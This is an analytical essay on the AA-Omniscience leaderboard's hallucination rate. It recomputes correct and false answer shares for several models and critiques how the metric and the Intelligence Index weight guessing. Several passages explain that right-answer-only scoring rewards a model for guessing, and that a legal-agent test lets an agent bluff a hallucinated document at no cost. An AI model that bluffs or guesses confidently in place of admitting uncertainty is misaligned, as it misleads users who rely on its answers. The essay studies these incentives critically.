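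The leaderboard also gives a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. The web page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate's denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. To find the share of all questions it answered wrongly, we multiply the rate by the share it did not answer correctly.

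In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, at 57 percent, but a hallucination rate of 86 percent. This means it gave wrong answers to 86 percent of the 43 percent of questions it didn't answer correctly. That is about 37 percent of all questions, or about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* gives this ratio as 1.51, apparently by dividing 86 by 57.

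The same calculation gives the full results for three other models. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Artificial Analysis' March 2026 leaderboard, and the last two rows are from early November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is calculated from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to exactly 100.

| Model | Test version | Correct | False | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
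|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 gave only slightly more correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its rate of false answers was about 14 points higher. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the November list. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of correct answers was about 9 points lower than Claude's and its rate of false answers about 17 points lower, so Carbon scores higher at any threshold above about 35 percent. A user who can easily check each answer might still prefer Claude.

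The rows for the two versions are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' description of its methods. Most models score lower on it, so easier questions can't explain the rise in the top net score from just above zero to 54 in a year. Memorised questions are also unlikely to explain it, because average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models.

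None of these figures measures over-refusal, but the stated-penalty experiment with GPT-5-mini suggests how large the effect of caution could be. If Carbon had guessed on every question it declined or answered only partly, and about one guess in eleven had been right, it would have scored 62 percent correct and 38 percent false. This is close to GPT-5.5's result on the older test, so two models could differ this much in false answers even with similar factual knowledge.

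### Problems with the hallucination rate

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In August 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Such a model can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model with GPT-5.5's results declined six questions in a hundred, then learned the answers to five of them. Its right answers would increase from 57 to 62 and its wrong answers would stay at 37, but its hallucination rate would rise from 86 to 97 percent. This is because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which would fall from 43 to 38.

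The company uses the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a single score that combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5 percent. With these weights, the model that learned five new facts would drop from about 6.4 to 6.3 points out of 15. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since it would rise by five points.

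The index removes much of the reward for guessing on these questions. A model that declined all of them would earn 5 of the 15 points, and one that answered all of them would have to get more than half right to do better. But a revised, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam counts for another 10 percent of the index and still gives points only for right answers. Models are prompted to state their confidence, but this doesn't affect the score.

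Another test on the company's website measures legal work by AI agents and gives no credit for a task if the finished document contains a material hallucination. This discourages hallucinations in work that would otherwise pass. But failing the task also scores zero, so an agent that expects to fail loses no points by bluffing. The test would favour admitting failure only if it scored a hallucination lower than a failure.

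### The 4.2 percent figure

In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a rate of 4.2 percent for Carbon, much lower than the 11 percent in the table. Voss attributed the figure to a 7 November update of the AA-Omniscience leaderboard and called it the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from the start of that month listed a rate of 4 percent for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. A mix-up between the two models seems the most likely explanation, though the company may have revised Carbon's result in the following days. The number is also close to the share of all questions Carbon answered wrongly, about 4.6 percent, but the published figures rule out a share below 4.3 percent, even after allowing for rounding.

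If 4.2 percent were the hallucination rate and accuracy had stayed the same, Carbon would have answered fewer than 2 percent of all questions wrongly. Voss's phrase "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions" suggests instead that it answered 4.2 percent of all questions wrongly.

Argon's low rate of false answers probably meant fewer correct ones too. Its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48 percent. Compared with Carbon, it gave at least about 10 points fewer correct answers and only two or three points fewer false ones. That trade would be worthwhile only at a threshold of roughly 80 percent or more.

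Voss also cites hallucination rates of 3.3 to 7 percent for models that summarise documents. Those figures measure faithfulness to a document, so they can't be compared with AA-Omniscience results.

### How web search changes the trade

Models take the AA-Omniscience test without tools, so it measures what they can recall from their weights. Many assistants can search the web, which helps most with published facts that the model hasn't learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for, all three invented an expansion without searching, either by choice or because they had no access to search. One correct expansion, the Production Guild of Great Britain, is the kind of fact that a search can find.

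Kalai and colleagues accept in their preprint that search reduces hallucination, but they point out that it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a model can't answer 40 of 100 questions from memory and a search finds the answers to 30 of them. On a test that counts only right answers, guessing on the other 10 still raises the model's expected score. Some of those 10 may have no published answer, such as the birthday of a private person. Search also does little for errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

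Searching also adds a new source of error, because a page may be wrong or may not support the claim the model cites it for. Voss describes a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which citations were wrong more often than answers on the three lowest-ranked platforms. This account is second-hand and gives no rates, so it is weak evidence about how common the problem is, but it illustrates why a test of an assistant with search should check citations and answers separately.

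### Do these results test the theoretical floor?

The lower bound for arbitrary facts is informative only for models close to generative calibration, and post-training can move the models on these leaderboards far from it. So a low rate of false answers from one of them doesn't contradict the theorem.

No result on such a leaderboard could refute the floor, as Carbon's results show. Carbon failed to answer about 41 percent of the questions correctly. Suppose, as the worst case, that all of those concerned facts missing from its training data, and that text from the same source would always have answered them. Carbon declined or partly answered about 37 percent of all questions. If we count all of these as declined, then δ, the miscalibration term in the bound, is at least 0.37. The minimum rate of false answers that the bound requires is then no higher than 41 − 37 percent, or about 5 percent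 using the unrounded figures, which is the share Carbon got wrong. The same would be true of any other model, because its correct, false and declined answers always add up to 100 percent.

A high error rate wouldn't confirm it either. The floor depends on the singleton rate, but Artificial Analysis chooses difficult questions and removes those that most models can answer, so the share of rare facts in its test reflects those choices. A model may also miss a question because it failed to store a fact it saw many times.

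A real test would compare a base model's false answers with those of the finished assistant, and would need a count of the singletons in the base model's training text. Developers have the models and data to do this, but the leaderboards cover only the finished assistants. Carbon answered 59 percent of all questions correctly and gave false answers to only about one in nine of the rest. Whatever its base model's minimum rate of false answers may be, the assistant doesn't have to guess on most of what it doesn't know.
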